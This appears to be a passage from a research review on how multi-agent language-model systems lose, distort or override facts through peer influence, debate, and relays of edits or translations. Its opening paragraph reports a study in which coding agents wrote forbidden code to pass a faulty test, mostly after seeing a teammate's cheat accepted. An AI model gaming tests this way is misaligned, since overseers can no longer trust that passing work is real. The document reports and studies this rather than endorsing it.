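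*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) found that cheating can spread in a similar way. Coding agents worked on problems with a faulty test that only forbidden code could pass. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Claude Opus 5.5 was an exception and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Some of the effect may come from the code itself, which showed agents a method that worked. In a smaller experiment, an unattributed snippet of cheating code also raised cheating, and attributing it to a teammate made no difference.

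### When the evidence stays in view

The investment agents' goal and the coding agents' rule stayed in their instructions throughout, so these agents departed from text they could still read. But following an instruction is different from using a contract or a patient's file, where an agent has to find and interpret facts.

Most of the question-answering experiments give agents even less to reread, and deferring to others can be sensible when an agent has no evidence. Hussain and Nielbo's models answered only 9.4% of SimpleQA questions correctly, so they had good reason to prefer an answer that four others agreed on. An agent with a contract in its context lacks that reason because it can check the text. The 71.0% rate on SimpleQA therefore shows how easily peers displace uncertain memories, but probably overstates how often they would displace a correct reading of a document.

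Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers*, tested this more directly. One agent answered a question and passed its message to a second, which also had the evidence needed to answer, such as the relevant paragraphs or a description of a database. The messages were real outputs rather than scripted ones. Across five models and five question sets, the second agent could answer 2,667 items correctly from the evidence alone. After reading the message, it got 297 of these (11.1%) wrong. The rate reached 32% for one pairing of model and question set.

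The total of 2,667 includes items on which the first agent was right, so the rate after a wrong message must have been higher than 11.1%. Chance variation explains little of this rate. In a matched test with database questions, GPT-4o-mini lost 17 correct answers when it saw the first agent's message and 2 when it had the same number of attempts without the message. Gong and colleagues examined 82 harmful changes and found that the second agent had adopted the first agent's specific mistake in 77 of them.

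Several obvious precautions failed. Calling the message an unverified tool output or removing its attribution made no detectable difference, which agrees with Hu and Qu's results. An instruction to prioritize the evidence did not help, and neither did having the second agent answer before it read the message. An independent first answer is therefore useful mainly if the system saves it and counts it in a vote.

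Reviewers read 60 written reasoning traces from the two stronger models, and in almost all of them the agent cited relevant evidence and then followed its peer anyway. This is the clearest evidence that peers can override a source that an agent has read. Written reasoning is not always a reliable account of how a model reached its answer, but the pattern fits the finding in *Silent Dissent* that agents which gave in still represented the fact behind their original answer.

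The messages also helped agents with items they could not solve alone, and on average the benefit and the harm nearly canceled out, for a net change of −0.6 points. Removing wrong messages improved accuracy, but removing right ones lowered it by more than 20 points, much like the trade-off between Resistance and Receptivity. The tests used short, complete evidence and only one handoff, so they don't show whether the harm grows when the evidence is a long document or the discussion lasts for many rounds.

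Cajas Ordóñez, Munnangi and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern with medical cases. In *Agents Catching Agents*, they gave Gemini 2.5 models a written case and planted answers from other agents. When two peers gave the same wrong answer, the models adopted it in 15 of 40 cases, although they had not chosen it when answering alone. When a single peer gave an arbitrary wrong answer, the models adopted it in none of 20 cases. They also adopted 42% of wrong answers that were worded confidently, compared with 14% of hedged ones.

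Peers had more influence when the evidence was an X-ray. Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues took 91 images that a model had read correctly and added a watermark that left the anatomy unchanged. The model then gave the wrong reading 43% of the time alone and 90% of the time with two mistaken peers. Even without peers, it evidently read these images unreliably, which would make a peer's claim harder to reject. On difficult written cases, telling the model to review its peers critically cut how often it adopted wrong answers from 64% to 12%. But the peers in that comparison were always wrong, and Hussain and Nielbo's results suggest that the same instruction could also make a model reject correct diagnoses.

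## Experiments that track source facts and answers through a discussion

Planting an answer shows how one message changes one reply. To see how losses build up, researchers have to let agents talk freely and record the results after every round. Wan and colleagues tracked the facts in the source this way, and Becker and colleagues tracked the group's answer. The agents in the two experiments could reread different material, so the experiments measure different kinds of loss.

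### Dealing out the facts

In *The Deliberative Illusion*, Wan and colleagues built a test called DELIBTRACE from 1,044 news articles and 710 Reddit posts in which people ask whether they have behaved badly. Each item comes with a yes-or-no question. GPT-5 split the background into short checkable statements (atomic facts) and merged or deleted overlapping ones. It then marked the facts that could influence the answer as critical. News articles averaged about 16 facts, 8 of them critical.

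GPT-5 also sorted the facts into four overlapping sets, each representing what one reader might know. Every agent received one set and a stance (yes or no) and wrote an opening post that had to mention every fact in its set. Over three more rounds, the agents read each other's posts and rewrote their own. After each round, GPT-5 checked which of the original facts each post contained.

The idea of dividing facts among participants comes from social psychology. *Consilience* (2026) describes the "hidden profile", a task in which the facts everyone knows favor a plausible but inferior option. The group can find the best option only by pooling facts that individual members hold. The paper cites a meta-analysis showing that human groups discuss facts everyone knows much more than facts only one member knows.

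Wan and colleagues score survival with the Jaccard index, which is the number of facts two sets share divided by the number of distinct facts across both. In one of their examples, a woman asks whether she is wrong to stop reminding her boyfriend to renew his passport before a trip. One agent started with six facts, including that the passport had expired in May 2018. Two rounds later, its post contained two of those facts and one from outside its original set. That made seven distinct facts across the two sets, so its score was 2/7, or 29%.

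The index falls when an agent learns from its peers. An agent that kept all six of its facts and added six new ones would score 50%. The group's score avoids this problem because it is the share of the full list of facts that at least one agent still mentions in its posts.

### How many facts survived

The table shows the group's score for critical facts, in percent, when every agent read every other agent.

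| Model and material | Opening posts | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, Reddit | 100 | 79.0 | 60.1 | 46.5 |
| GPT-4.1, news | 100 | 65.9 | 43.5 | 32.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Reddit | 100 | 92.9 | 84.7 | 76.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, news | 99.9 | 84.9 | 72.7 | 64.8 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash, Reddit | 100 | 95.2 | 85.2 | 78.3 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash, news | 99.8 | 92.4 | 80.0 | 71.5 |

GPT-4.1 lost even more of the critical news facts when agents read only their neighbors' messages in a two-way chain or a tree. In both layouts, more than 72% of those facts had disappeared by the third round. For the other two models, the layout changed the final share of facts lost by less than three percentage points.

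GPT-4.1's concise style may explain part of its larger loss. When Wan and colleagues asked the models to describe 100 other news articles briefly, GPT-4.1 wrote 87 words on average, compared with 133 for Qwen and 146 for Gemini.

### The facts were no longer in the prompt

Only the opening prompt lists the agent's facts. Later prompts contain only the question, the agent's own previous post, the other agents' posts, and instructions to keep known facts and details. If no agent mentions a fact in one round, it is absent from every agent's context in the next, and it can return only if a model guesses it or knows it from training.

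The data-processing inequality therefore applies to the whole group's posts, and the experiment measures how quickly information is lost. For GPT-4.1 on news, 66% of the remaining critical facts survived the first round, 66% the second and 74% the third. For Qwen, the figures were 93%, 87% and 89%. These figures fit a fairly constant rate of loss better than a large loss at the first handoff followed by stability.

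Wan and colleagues did not test a setup in which the software repeats each agent's facts in every prompt, which could let an agent restore a detail it had dropped a round earlier. Their results therefore do not show that agents ignore facts they can still read.

### Rewriting with and without other agents

Agents could lose facts by repeatedly rewriting their posts, even without a discussion. To test this, Wan and colleagues had GPT-4.1 agents revise their own posts for three rounds without reading anyone else's. On news, the agents lost 19.2% of the critical facts, compared with 67.8% in the full discussion, so rewriting alone produced a little over a quarter of the loss.

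This is strong evidence that reading other agents' posts speeds up the loss, but it leaves several explanations open. An agent in a discussion has more text to read and more arguments to answer, yet the prompt still asks for one paragraph. It may drop facts because it needs room for replies, because the extra text distracts it, or because its peers' arguments make the facts seem less important. Unrelated posts of the same length would again be a useful control. Wan and colleagues also report their own control only for GPT-4.1, the model that lost the most facts.

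### How reliable the count is

An agent may leave a fact out of a post without having forgotten it. Omissions matter more in DELIBTRACE than in most systems because the posts are the group's only memory. Even so, a fact missing from the final posts may have been in an agent's context when it chose its final stance.

Some omissions are also useful, because one paragraph cannot repeat 16 facts and give a clear opinion. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that they have no threshold for separating useful compression from harmful loss. The critical label narrows the problem, but its definition is broad, and GPT-5 applied it to about half of the news facts and nearly two thirds of the Reddit facts.

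When human annotators chose which of two facts was critical, they matched GPT-5's label 77% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. When they identified which facts a text mentioned, they matched it 90% of the time. Wan and colleagues do not report separate figures for posts from later rounds, where heavy paraphrasing makes it harder to tell whether a fact is still present. GPT-5 was also instructed not to count a fact that a post supported only in part. If a post said the passport had expired "long ago", GPT-5 would therefore not count the fact about May 2018 as present, even if the exact month made no difference to the question.

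### Whether the losses change judgments

The surviving facts tended to be more general than the lost ones. GPT-5 rated the facts from 1 (a specific detail) to 5 (a highly abstract statement), and the average was 2.73 for surviving facts and 2.33 for lost facts. The difference is statistically significant but small.

GPT-5 also judged whether the surviving facts would seriously mislead a reader about the original event. For the facts that at least one agent still mentioned, the share of misleading cases rose from 31% in the first round to 65% in the third on Reddit posts, and from 34% to 58% on news. For the facts that all agents mentioned, the share was already 90% or more in the first round and barely changed. This second result is weak evidence about the effect of discussion, because the agents started with different facts and so had few in common.

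In another test, Wan and colleagues used Reddit cases where people largely agreed and a single model gave the right judgment after reading the full background. After a discussion, most agents gave the wrong judgment in 19.2% of these cases. The match with the 19.2% in the control is a coincidence. Wan and colleagues attribute these errors to lost facts, but DELIBTRACE also gives agents opposing stances at the start, so some may have argued for the wrong answer from the first post. Restoring the missing facts before the final vote would show how many of the errors came from losing them.

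The group's majority answer also tended to match the answer the same model gave alone, usually in 65% to 76% of cases. Wan and colleagues interpret this as a pull toward the model's prior. But the model had read the full background before answering alone, so a match could also mean that the discussion preserved enough evidence to reach the conclusion the background supports. Asking the model the question without the background would measure its prior more directly.

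### Personas, mixed groups and false claims

Telling agents to be stubborn kept their stances more diverse but hardly changed how many facts remained. Agents can evidently keep an opinion while losing the facts behind it.

Mixing models seemed to help more, probably mainly because the mixed group included two models that drop fewer facts. On news, a group that combined GPT-4.1, Gemini and Qwen kept 59.8% of the critical facts, compared with 35.7% for a group of three GPT versions. When each model in the mixed group worked only with copies of itself, the three kept 32.2%, 64.8% and 71.5%, an average of 56.2%. The mixed group did only slightly better than this average, so diversity itself probably added little.

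Wan and colleagues also added an agent that argued from a false version of the news story. The false claim appeared in 58.9% of final group outputs, even though GPT-4.1 could identify every such claim when it had the complete article. Comparing this figure with the survival rate of true facts would be misleading because GPT-5, when scoring, counted a partial statement of the false claim as present but a partial statement of a true fact as absent.

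### Opinions that change without peers

Agents' stances converged as facts disappeared, but Wan and colleagues report the control without interaction only for facts, so their results don't show whether the discussion caused the convergence. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) tested stances with a similar control. Six agents, three on each side of a policy question, debated for three rounds and could read the whole transcript. In the control, each agent saw only its own earlier turns.

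Groups of GPT-6 Sol agents often moved from an even split to a clear majority. But in five of the six models that Jang and colleagues tested, the groups ended with nearly the same average split whether or not agents could read each other. Many agents therefore changed sides without influence from peers. Restating an agent's starting position in one line sharply reduced these changes in every model.

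The questions concerned public policy and had no correct answers, so the result may not carry over to a contract or a medical case. It still shows that convergence is weak evidence of peer pressure unless researchers also test agents alone. In DELIBTRACE, that test indicated that interaction between agents contributed to the loss of facts, at least for GPT-4.1.

### Scoring the answer at every turn

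Becker and colleagues track the quality of the group's answer instead of the facts in its messages. Let *M* be a score from 0 to 1, *y* the reference answer and *ŷ*ᵣ the group's answer after turn *r*. Their FOCUS measure is the change in score from one turn to the next:

FOCUSᵣ = *M*(*ŷ*ᵣ, *y*) − *M*(*ŷ*ᵣ₋₁, *y*).

Suppose a group answers a multiple-choice question correctly for three turns, incorrectly in turns four and five, and correctly again in turns six and seven. FOCUS is −1 at turn four, when the debate drifts, +1 at turn six, when it recovers, and 0 otherwise. These values add up to 0, but they would have added up to −1 if the group had kept the wrong answer. The sum always equals the last score minus the first because the intermediate scores cancel out.

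In the main experiments, three copies of Llama-3.1-70B with different expert roles debated for seven turns and voted on a solution after each turn. The table compares the group's scores after the first and seventh turns, with results given as percentages of debates. The last column covers the debates that drifted at any point and shows how many of them recovered.

| Task | Better | Worse | Drifted, then recovered |
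|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrasing (ETPC) | 26.5 | 69.5 | 19.8 |
| One-sentence summaries (XSum) | 37.9 | 54.1 | 19.0 |
| Translation (WMT19) | 13.2 | 69.9 | 8.5 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 6.1 | 11.8 | 44.7 |
| Exam questions (MMLU-Pro) | 4.0 | 8.7 | 25.9 |
| Difficult science questions (GPQA) | 8.1 | 8.7 | 23.3 |
| Moral judgments (ETHICS) | 5.7 | 8.2 | 45.4 |
| Filling in a blank (WinoGrande) | 6.8 | 8.6 | 39.4 |
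| Multi-step questions (StrategyQA) | 3.7 | 5.8 | 18.5 |
| Algebra (AQUA-RAT) | 3.8 | 4.7 | 39.1 |

The share of debates that drifted at some point ranged from 7% on StrategyQA to 89% on paraphrasing. The rates for writing tasks are high partly because any change of wording can lower the score. In one example, the reference translation is "To give such a statement would be arrogant and presumptuous." The agents replaced "To make such a statement would be arrogant and condescending" with "To make such an assertion would be presumptuous and condescending." Both versions are reasonable, but the score used here, which measures word sequences shared with the reference, fell from 56.6 out of 100 to zero.

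The seven tasks in the lower part of the table, from instructions to algebra, have right and wrong answers, so their drift rates are easier to interpret. But many debates also improved. On GPQA, 59 debates got worse and 55 got better, so accuracy barely changed. On MMLU-Pro, 97 of 1,119 got worse and 45 got better, a net loss of 4.6 percentage points. The net loss across the seven tasks ranged from 0.6 to 5.7 points. Random changes could produce some of this loss, because a group that starts with more right answers than wrong ones has more chances to get worse than to improve.

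Becker and colleagues also tested a stronger model, GPT-5-mini, on MMLU-Pro. In 355 debates, no group stayed correct through all seven turns, and 59% ended with a lower score than they started with. These results are hard to believe, and the researchers do not explain them. They may reflect a problem with extracting or scoring the answers.

### Drift with the task still in view

Every prompt in these debates repeated the task and its input alongside the one earlier turn that the agents could see, so the source was neither missing nor crowded out by a long transcript. The remaining possibilities are that the agents neglected the source, were influenced by their peers, or made mistakes that a model might also make when revising alone.

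In one debate, the agents misread a sentence that was still in their prompt. They had to complete the statement that Jan dusted the dresser more often than the fan "because the _ was easier to reach." They first chose the dresser. Then one agent proposed that the fan "was harder to reach", which is true but changes the sentence. In the next turn, the other two adopted this wording, and the group chose the fan, which completes the reworded sentence instead of the original one.

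Accuracy fell most between the first and second turns. On MMLU-Pro, it dropped 2.3 points, and none of the next five changes exceeded 1 point. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, similarly found that errors in forming a consensus became more common in round two, when agents first saw each other's responses.

The instructions may also encourage drift. Each prompt tells the agent to improve the current solution. In 99% of debates the agents first agreed within two turns, but they had to continue until the seventh, with little to do except revise an answer they had already accepted. Becker and colleagues did not compare these debates with one agent revising its answer seven times, so it is unclear how much of the decline would also occur with a single agent.

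The name "problem drift" can also be read to mean that agents wander away from the task, which FOCUS does not measure. Becker and colleagues tested an alternative that compared the meaning of the messages with that of the task description. Its values had almost no correlation with the changes in accuracy (0.024). This comparison is crude, but given the result, a falling score should not count as evidence that the discussion went off topic.

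### What experts saw in the drifting debates

Eight experts in language processing read excerpts to find the causes of the drift in 170 debates. Each excerpt contained the turn in which the score fell and the turn before it. The experts could choose several labels for one excerpt.

| Problem | Excerpts |
|---|---|
| Lack of progress, such as repetition | 60 |
| Low-quality feedback, such as excessive criticism or agreement | 45 |
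| Lack of clarity, such as overanalysis | 43 |
| Failure to follow the task | 35 |
| Knowledge gap, such as invented facts | 28 |
| Logical error | 28 |
| Low-quality engagement, such as ignoring others | 25 |
| Language error | 23 |
| None of these | 29 |
| Other | 8 |

Failure to follow the task is the label closest to losing the source. In one such case, the instructions asked agents to repeat a question about the actor who played Gandalf without changing a word, and then answer it. The group did so in the first turn. In the second, one agent added details about Gandalf the Grey and Gandalf the White, and the others accepted a version that no longer met the requirements. (The experts' example files this under low-quality feedback, which shows how much the labels overlap.)

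The labels describe what accompanied the drift and do not establish its causes. Only one expert read each excerpt, knowing it came from a debate whose score had fallen. The experts did not label excerpts from debates without drift. If agents repeat themselves just as often in successful debates, repetition cannot explain the failures. Becker and colleagues note that lack of progress cannot lower the score by itself, because the answer also has to change. Their drift detector, DRIFTJudge, and their feedback agent, DRIFTPolicy, are meant to catch such changes during the debate.

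### Disagreement about longer debates

Other experiments have produced mixed results on whether extra rounds reduce accuracy. *L-MAD* found that accuracy gradually declined in legal reasoning. *M3MAD-Bench* (2026) found that accuracy mostly fluctuated or leveled off, with a slight fall on one mathematics test, while adding agents generally helped. *The Value of Variance* (2026) reports that accuracy in ordinary debate rose by about 2% to 3% for every five extra rounds, in groups of five agents that used different models.

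*The Cost of Consensus* (2026) compares debate among copies of one model with agents that correct their own answers in isolation, a control that Becker and colleagues' study lacked. It examines 100 questions that isolated Ministral agents solved and debating ones did not. In 96 of them, at least one of the ten debating agents was right in the first round, and in 56 a majority was, but the group still discarded the right answer. These questions were selected because debate failed on them, so they do not show how often debating groups discard right answers overall.

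### Whether debate has to fail

In *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) attribute failures in multi-agent debate to the goals that designers give the agents. In competitive debate, each agent defends an assigned answer and tries to persuade a judge, so it benefits from convincing but false claims. In consensus-seeking debate, agents revise toward agreement and may give up a correct objection. Chen and colleagues propose a collaborative form, in which agents point out what the other has missed, accept its valid points and leave the decision to a judge.

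Their mathematical argument applies the data-processing inequality to the step from the full transcript to a consensus. An ideal judge who reads all the disagreements should do at least as well as one who sees only the points of agreement. In competitive debate, the messages at worst contain no information about the answer, and an ideal judge would then ignore them and do no worse than without a debate. Real judges can do much worse because the messages may mislead them.

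In the experiments, two agents had to say whether a GPT-4 response contained an error. The table shows average F2 scores over ten runs. F2 combines precision and recall but gives more weight to recall, the share of errors that the agents found. The first model in each pair also served as the judge.

| Pair | Better agent alone | Competitive | Consensus-seeking | Collaborative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
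| GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-70B | 81.0 | 62.1 | 82.1 | 83.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-4o-mini | 81.0 | 71.0 | 82.4 | 83.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini and Mistral Small | 81.0 | 42.9 | 76.9 | 79.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B and Mistral Small | 77.3 | 60.8 | 77.2 | 79.8 |

Debate doesn't always reduce performance. When GPT-4o-mini and Llama worked together, collaborative debate scored 2.6 and 2.1 points higher than the better of the two models alone, and consensus-seeking debate also scored slightly higher. But GPT-4o-mini did better alone than with the weaker Mistral Small. In a separate test using the same amount of compute, collaborative debate also beat a vote over repeated answers from one model. Collaborative debate didn't get worse as the number of rounds grew, while competitive debate did.

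The collaborative method differs from the others in its procedure as well as its goal. The agents debate only if their first answers disagree, so they cannot talk each other out of an answer they already share. Every prompt repeats the material under review and includes an instruction for the debaters to quote it. Software checks each quotation against the original and marks it as verified or unverified for the judge. The agents also state their confidence and name a possible weakness in their own argument.

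Chen and colleagues tested three of these features by removing the quotation checks, the confidence statements and the self-criticism. With Llama and GPT-4o-mini, the average score fell only from 86.2 to 85.6. The score fell from 89.0 to 84.1 on the task of checking claims against supplied evidence, but rose from 79.7 to 82.8 on questions that depended more on general knowledge. These are single runs with 140 responses per task, but the pattern suggests that such checks help most when the answer is in the source. The reduced version also had almost no advantage over consensus-seeking debate, which scored 85.5 with the same two models in the main single-run comparison. This weakens the claim that a collaborative goal is enough.

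The benefit also seems to require that the debaters be different models. When both debaters were GPT-4o-mini, collaborative debate scored 80.9 and competitive debate 61.2, compared with 82.2 for the model alone. Every agent in Becker and colleagues' groups also used the same model, a condition in which even collaborative debate brought no gain.

The material under review was short, with average inputs of 119 to 523 tokens, and the prompts repeated it throughout. Chen and colleagues' results therefore do not contradict the loss of facts in DELIBTRACE, where the agents had no source to return to.

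## Relay experiments, where each agent works from the previous agent's output

In a relay, the first agent works from the original and every later agent works only from the text it receives. Wan and colleagues' agents also lost access to their facts after the opening posts, but they still had peers to answer and positions to defend, while agents in a relay have no discussion. If a fact is missing at the end, later agents' inattention to the original can't be the reason, because they never had it. Any agent can still misread or neglect the text it was given, and by the data-processing inequality, the agents after it can only guess at what it dropped. Relay experiments measure how much information is lost this way.

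### A hundred translations

In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) modeled their experiment on the children's game in which players whisper a message along a line. In each of 100 rounds, a model translated an English text into another language and back, and the result became the input for the next round. The original texts were 100 to 200 words long and came from book summaries, film scripts and news articles. The main models were Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B.

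One news article reported that a lorry driver was fined after slabs fell off his vehicle and wrecked a passing car worth £50,000. Llama repeatedly translated it into Thai and back. After ten rounds, the bus in the text was fined $50,000 because a large rock had fallen from it. After 50 rounds, the bus received $50,000 in compensation, and after 100 rounds a small car did. The number 50,000 stayed the same in every round, but its currency and meaning changed.

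The researchers measured such changes with FActScore. A second model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, split each new version into short claims and checked them against the original. A score of 1 means the original supports every claim. FActScore does not penalize omissions, so a version reduced to a single true sentence would still score 1. The researchers also measured word overlap with the original, which falls when details disappear or when a model rephrases them.

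The language made a large difference. The models lost facts slowly through French, German and Dutch and fastest through Thai, and Mistral lost them faster than Llama in every language. Mohamed and colleagues suggest that the languages differed because the models had seen less text in some of them during training. They report the speed of loss as an average gradient, which on the news articles ranged from −0.004 for Llama through French to −0.038 for Mistral through Thai. These figures can't be average losses per round over the whole chain, since 100 rounds at 0.038 would take 3.8 off a score that starts at 1. We can use them to rank the languages but not to estimate how much of a text survives.

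Chains with several languages lost nearly everything within ten rounds. When each round passed through both French and Thai, with Llama or Mistral chosen at random for each translation, the score was 0.063 after ten rounds and 0.04 after 100. Adding Chinese and German lowered the ten-round score to 0.054. The researchers attribute this drop to complexity, but the added languages also raised the number of translations per round from three to five, or from 30 to 50 over ten rounds. The extra translations alone could explain the small difference.

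Two settings reduced the loss, at least in tests with Llama on 30 news articles. The first was temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each token. At a temperature close to zero, the score dipped in the first two rounds of French translation and then held steady, while at 1.0 it kept falling. A model without randomness always translates the same text the same way, so once a text comes through a round unchanged, it stays unchanged in every later round, along with any errors from the first rounds. The second setting was a stricter prompt, which told the model not to add, omit or modify any details.

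Models also steadily lost facts when they rephrased English articles under instructions to keep the full meaning, so translation isn't the only cause of such losses. But all the models in these experiments had only seven to nine billion parameters.

### Edits that should cancel out

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) describes a relay with much stronger models and more realistic work. Its benchmark, DELEGATE-52, uses real documents from 52 fields, including accounting, crystallography and music notation. Each task is a pair of edits that should cancel out. In one task, a model splits a nonprofit's ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merges the files back into one ledger in date order. If the model makes no mistakes, the result matches the original ledger, so the researchers can score it against the original instead of writing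 a reference answer.

Each edit takes place in a new session. The model receives the current files and one instruction, but no record of earlier edits and no copy of the original. The sequence is therefore a relay, although the same model makes every edit. The main experiment ran ten pairs of edits, or 20 interactions, on documents of a few thousand tokens.

A separate program for each field compares the final document with the original. The recipe program extracts the ingredients, steps and tips. The score stays the same if 200 grams of butter becomes 0.2 kilograms, but drops sharply if it becomes 800 grams.

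All 19 models damaged the documents. After 20 interactions, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 80.9%, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 73.1% and GPT 5.4 scored 71.5%, an average loss of about 25% for these three. The average loss across all the models was 50%. Python code was the only one of the 52 fields in which most models, 17 of the 19, scored at least 98%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model, reached that level in 11 fields. Models generally did better with repetitive, highly structured files than with ordinary prose.

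Much of the 25% of content that Laban and colleagues describe as lost was still there in the strongest models but had become wrong. Such errors are harder for a reader to notice than omissions. Missing elements accounted for only 22% to 27% of the loss in the two Claude models, compared with 70% to 73% in the much weaker GPT 4o and GPT 5 Nano.

The scores may be slightly too high, because a model that carries out only part of an edit has less to undo. When GPT 5.4 reviewed a sample of the edits, it classified 16.7% as partial. The method also excludes tasks that can't be reversed, such as summarizing, where an agent has to decide what to leave out.

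The 25% figure describes the best models of early 2026, and those available at the end of the year probably lose less. The most recent GPT model in the test dates from March 2026, and scores in that family had risen from 14.7% to 71.5% over the preceding 16 months.

### Document size, extra files and tools

The table shows GPT 5.4's percentage scores under different conditions. The two rows on document size come from a separate set of list-like documents without extra files, so they are best compared with each other.

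| Condition | After 2 interactions | After 20 interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Main experiment | 94.3 | 71.5 |
| Without irrelevant files | 94.7 | 77.8 |
| With tools | 89.2 | 68.3 |
| Documents of 1,000 tokens | 97.3 | 91.4 |
| Documents of 10,000 tokens | 90.1 | 59.9 |

The main experiment included 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of files that covered related topics but weren't needed for the edits. Removing these files made little difference at first but raised the final score by 6.3 points. So distraction can make an agent in a relay lose content at every step, even though it has no discussion to read.

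Scores fell more for larger documents, and the gap grew over time. Each additional 1,000 tokens lowered the score by about 0.7 points after two interactions and 3.6 points after 20. The effect of size grew more slowly than it would have by simple addition, although Laban and colleagues write that it snowballs. If each of the ten pairs of edits had lowered the score by another 0.7 points, the difference would have reached 7 points.

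All four models tested with tools did worse than they did without them, by an average of 6 points, even though a model that edits a file with a short program doesn't have to write out the whole document again. The models usually wrote out the files anyway, and using the tools meant reading two to five times as many tokens. GPT 5.4 and GPT 5.2 ran code more often than the two older models and lost only about 3 points each. Microsoft Research's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* cautions that this was a simplified setup, and that commercial systems can reduce the damage with repeated checks and specialized tools. That is plausible, but Microsoft sells such systems and the notes contain no measurements of them.

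### Why the loss slows down

GPT 5.4 scored 94.3% after the first pair of edits. If every pair had preserved the same share of the remaining score, the score after ten pairs would have been 0.943¹⁰, or about 56%, but it was 71.5%. The first pair lowered the score by 5.7%, while the tenth lowered the remaining score by 0.8%.

Repetition explains part of why the loss slows. Most documents came with fewer than ten pairs of edits, so the researchers reused some. When they repeated a single pair ten times, GPT 5.4 finished at 87.1%, compared with 66.9% when the edits varied. An edit apparently causes most of its damage the first time. But every document had at least five different pairs, and the loss was already slowing before any pair was repeated. The fifth pair removed 3.2% of what remained.

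Another reason is that the average combines easy and difficult documents. Suppose two thirds of the documents lose nothing, while the others lose 17.1% of their remaining content with every pair of edits. The table compares this assumption with GPT 5.4's actual scores and with a constant loss for all documents.

| Interactions | Actual score | Same loss for all documents | Two thirds lose nothing |
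|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 94.3 | 94.3 | 94.3 |
| 6 | 85.4 | 83.9 | 85.7 |
| 10 | 79.4 | 74.6 | 79.7 |
| 14 | 74.6 | 66.3 | 75.6 |
| 20 | 71.5 | 55.6 | 71.8 |

In the last column, each document's rate of loss stays constant. The average loss slows because the fragile documents have less and less left to lose. The close match doesn't prove that this is what happened, and the division into safe and fragile documents is too simple. It implies that the score could never fall below 66.7%, but when Laban and colleagues extended the relay to 100 interactions, GPT 5.4's score fell to 58.7% and showed no sign of leveling off.

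Although the averages fell smoothly, most pairs of edits did little harm to individual documents and a few did a lot. Drops of at least 10 points in a single pair accounted for 81% of GPT 5.4's total loss. About 14% of its runs had such a drop in the first pair of edits. Of the runs that had none before the tenth pair, only about 4% had one then, presumably because these runs involved easier documents and edits the model had already handled.

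Results from the first few handoffs therefore predict the outcome of a long relay poorly. Extrapolating from the early rate of loss can overestimate the final loss, as it does for GPT 5.4. Models with similar early scores can also finish far apart. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 scored 91.5% and 91.1% after two interactions, but 48.3% and 64.1% at the end.

### Chains that correct errors

A perfect text can only get worse as agents relay it. *Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) instead studied chains whose first text already contained mistakes, and found that later agents removed many of them.

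Two or three agents took turns writing about a topic such as photosynthesis, black holes or the Roman Empire. The researchers split each response into claims, compared the claims with reference facts, and had a language model judge them. They combined the results into a hallucination score from 0 to 1, where lower is better. In 250 chains of three agents, this score fell from 0.422 for the first agent to 0.272 for the last. Factual accuracy, scored separately, fell from 0.789 to 0.769. Across all the chains, the score for response quality fell by an average of 0.017 per handoff.

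Every agent in these chains saw the original prompt and all earlier responses, so the chains were not strict relays. There was also no source document to lose track of. The agents could draw on what they had learned about photosynthesis in training, which gave later agents a basis for rejecting earlier mistakes.

The order of the models accounts for some of the improvement. The published averages match exactly if GPT-5.3 always wrote first and LLaMA-3-70B always wrote third, so the main comparison is also between two different models. A further test varied the order. GPT-5.3 averaged 0.418 when it wrote first, and chains in which it wrote last ended at 0.326 or 0.338. Reading earlier responses therefore seems to have helped GPT-5.3, but by 0.08 to 0.09 rather than the 0.15 in the main result.

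Jamshidi and colleagues also followed individual claims from one agent to the next.

| What happened to the claim | Share of cases (%) |
|---|---|
| Corrected | 35.2 |
| False claim kept | 21.3 |
| False claim weakened | 19.4 |
| Deleted | 11.4 |
| False claim made worse | 7.3 |
| True claim distorted or needlessly removed | 3.8 |
| Otherwise changed | 1.6 |

Agents can correct false claims and lose true ones in the same revision. Suppose a first draft contains six true claims and four false ones. The next agent corrects one false claim, deletes two others, and deletes two true claims that it considers doubtful or unimportant. The new draft has five true claims instead of six and one false claim instead of four, so the share of false claims falls from 40% to 17%. A score that averages over the claims in a text improves, while a count of surviving facts, like the one in DELIBTRACE, falls.

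Cautious rewriting can have the same effect without deleting anything. If an agent replaces "in May 2018" with "several years ago", the claim is less likely to be wrong but also less useful. Jamshidi and colleagues suggest that such replacements explain part of the decline in accuracy and quality.

Whether later agents can correct an error depends on what else they know. Many models can recognize a false statement about photosynthesis, but none knows from training what a lorry driver's fine was or what notice period a private contract specifies. General knowledge could even introduce errors. If a contract has an unusual notice period of 75 days, an agent that expects 60 might change it to 60, and the agents after it would have no reason to change it back.

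In *The Delegation Danger Band* (2026), agents inherited a conclusion that later data had overturned. The stronger models resisted it when they also received a corrected note backed by other evidence. Without that note, every model tended to follow the outdated conclusion, and accuracy fell by 33 to 78 percentage points.

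## Studies of the records of failed discussions

Researchers can also work backward from failed discussions through trace analysis. A trace is the full record of a run, including the agents' messages, their tool calls and the final answer. Researchers collect many traces, label the errors in each one and, ideally, compare failed runs with successful ones.

*AgentRx* (2026) describes a common way to develop the labels. Three annotators read traces step by step and wrote a short note on every failure, without a prepared list of categories. They grouped the notes into categories until new traces contained no new kinds of failure, and then applied the fixed categories to the remaining traces. They also marked the critical failure step, the earliest failure from which the agent did not recover.

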